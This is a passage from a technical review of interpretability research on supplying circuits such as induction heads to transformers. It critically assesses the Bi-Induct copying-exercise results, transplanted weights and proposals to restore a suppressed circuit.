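The experiment is better evidence that the recall circuit speeds up learning than that learning requires it. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of every head in every layer, so they supplied much more than the intended recall circuit. Runs with untrained or early patterns resembled suppression because they prevented the model from developing its own attention, but they also blocked any other method that relied on learned attention. Apart from the basic learning curves, most of the experiments used a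 single seed.

Zucchet and colleagues found the same three phases in a recurrent model, which carries information from one token to the next without attention heads. An attention circuit therefore cannot be a prerequisite for learning facts in every kind of network, though it may still be one in transformers.

### When a supplied circuit does not fit

Supplying a circuit can also interfere with the network. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, the network learned much more slowly. They suspected that some of these heads normally help with copying, and their ablations support this. When they removed the five first-layer heads that did not specialise in the previous token from the trained network, while preserving where the second layer attended, accuracy fell to 34%.

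Transplanted weights may also be a poor match for the new network. Singh and colleagues copied the first layer of a fully trained network into a new one and kept it frozen. The new network learned much faster when both had started from the same random weights than when they had started from different ones. Networks can represent the same information in different directions within the residual stream, so a circuit copied from one network may write information in directions that the other network's later layers don't read.

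If supplying a circuit fails to speed up learning, the capability may not depend on the circuit, or the supplied version may not fit the new network. This is why Singh and colleagues clamped activations instead of weights in their main experiments. A researcher could also check the fit by testing whether the network can perform the circuit's own task.

### Adding practice at copying

The simplest way to promote induction heads is to give a model more practice at copying. Sabry and Belz (2025) did this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct, which adds short copying exercises to ordinary training text. They trained models with about 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters.

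Each exercise contained 20 random tokens, a space, and the same tokens again. In one version, the second copy kept the original order, which rewards induction. In another, it was reversed, and a third mixed the two. An exercise had a 50% chance of appearing before each natural text at the start of training, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end.

Sabry and Belz compared these models with others trained only on natural text, using three seeds for each condition. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same sequence length, so they used the same amount of compute.

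At the two smaller sizes, the exercises slightly increased the number of heads that showed induction. With the best version of the exercises at each size, the number of heads with a positive score, among the highest-scoring heads in each layer, rose from 3 to 5 in the smallest model and from 7 to 8 in the middle one. The heads also appeared in earlier layers, but Sabry and Belz measured them only at the end of training, so it is unknown whether they formed earlier in training.

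The result reversed at 1 billion parameters. The natural-text model had 12 such heads, while the model trained on forward copying had 6. The natural-text model's first induction heads were also stronger and in earlier layers. The paper's general claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction therefore does not hold for its largest models.

The table shows the other main results at this size. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower values are better. Accuracy is the average over 19 tasks from the collection that Todd and colleagues used, with ten examples per prompt. The last two columns show the relative change in accuracy after ablation.

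| Training data, 1B models | Perplexity | Accuracy | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 14.1 | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copying | 14.9 | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward copying | 14.9 | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 14.9 | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Practice at copying did not improve few-shot learning. Ten of the 19 tasks are extractive, such as choosing the first word in a list, and should benefit most from better copying. But their average was lower with forward copying (16.4%) than without it (20.3%). The average on the nine abstractive tasks was also lower with forward copying (13.8%) than without it (19.8%). On 14 standard benchmarks, all four kinds of 1-billion-parameter model averaged about 24%.

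The lower scores more likely came from the exercises replacing natural text, a possibility Sabry and Belz acknowledge, than from induction heads harming few-shot learning. Forward and backward copying had almost the same effect on accuracy, although only forward copying rewards induction. If each exercise occupied a whole training sequence, the exercises would have replaced more than a fifth of the natural text. A control with the same number of random, unrepeated snippets would separate the effect of losing that text from the effect of copying.

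Sabry and Belz's main conclusion, based on the ablations, is that training on natural text produces induction heads that the model relies on, while the exercises produce extra heads that can substitute for one another. If so, a circuit can become easier to detect without becoming more important to the model's performance.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The ablation removed the highest-scoring head in each layer, which meant 30 heads at 1 billion parameters. By the paper's count, 12 of the 30 showed induction in the natural-text model, but only 6 did in the forward-copying model. Ablation may have done more damage to the natural-text model simply because it removed twice as many induction heads.

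At 500 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy by 14.6% in the natural-text model and 10.3% in the forward-copying model. But ablating random heads lowered accuracy by 4.2% in the natural-text model and raised it by 3.8% in the forward-copying model. Relative to random heads, induction heads therefore mattered more in the forward-copying model (a difference of 14.1 points) than in the natural-text model (10.4 points). Unlike Yin and Steinhardt, Sabry and Belz did not exclude induction heads that also act as function-vector heads.

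Even so, Bi-Induct gives reasonable evidence that more induction is not sufficient for better few-shot learning. At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises slightly increased the number of induction heads without clearly improving accuracy. Induction heads could still be a prerequisite, because ordinary training may already produce as many as the model needs. Adding more would then not help, but removing them all could still prevent the capability from developing.

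### Restoring a circuit after suppressing it

Supplying a circuit could help test whether it is necessary if researchers combined this with suppression. Suppose an intervention weakens both the circuit and a capability. Researchers could repeat the run with the same intervention while supplying the circuit. If the capability returned, the loss of the circuit probably caused the original failure. If the capability did not return even though the supplied circuit worked in its new setting, it would be more plausible that the intervention had impaired the capability directly.

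Thresholded-HAPAX would be a useful model to try this on, because it did much worse than Vanilla on abstractive tasks. Researchers could retrain it with the same mask but give some of its heads the induction attention patterns of an ordinary model, as Zucchet and colleagues did with patterns for recalling facts. But under this mask, the model might use the supplied attention to avoid the copied token, so they would have to clamp the heads' output as well as their attention. They would also have to check that the model could copy random sequences again before testing it on abstractive tasks.
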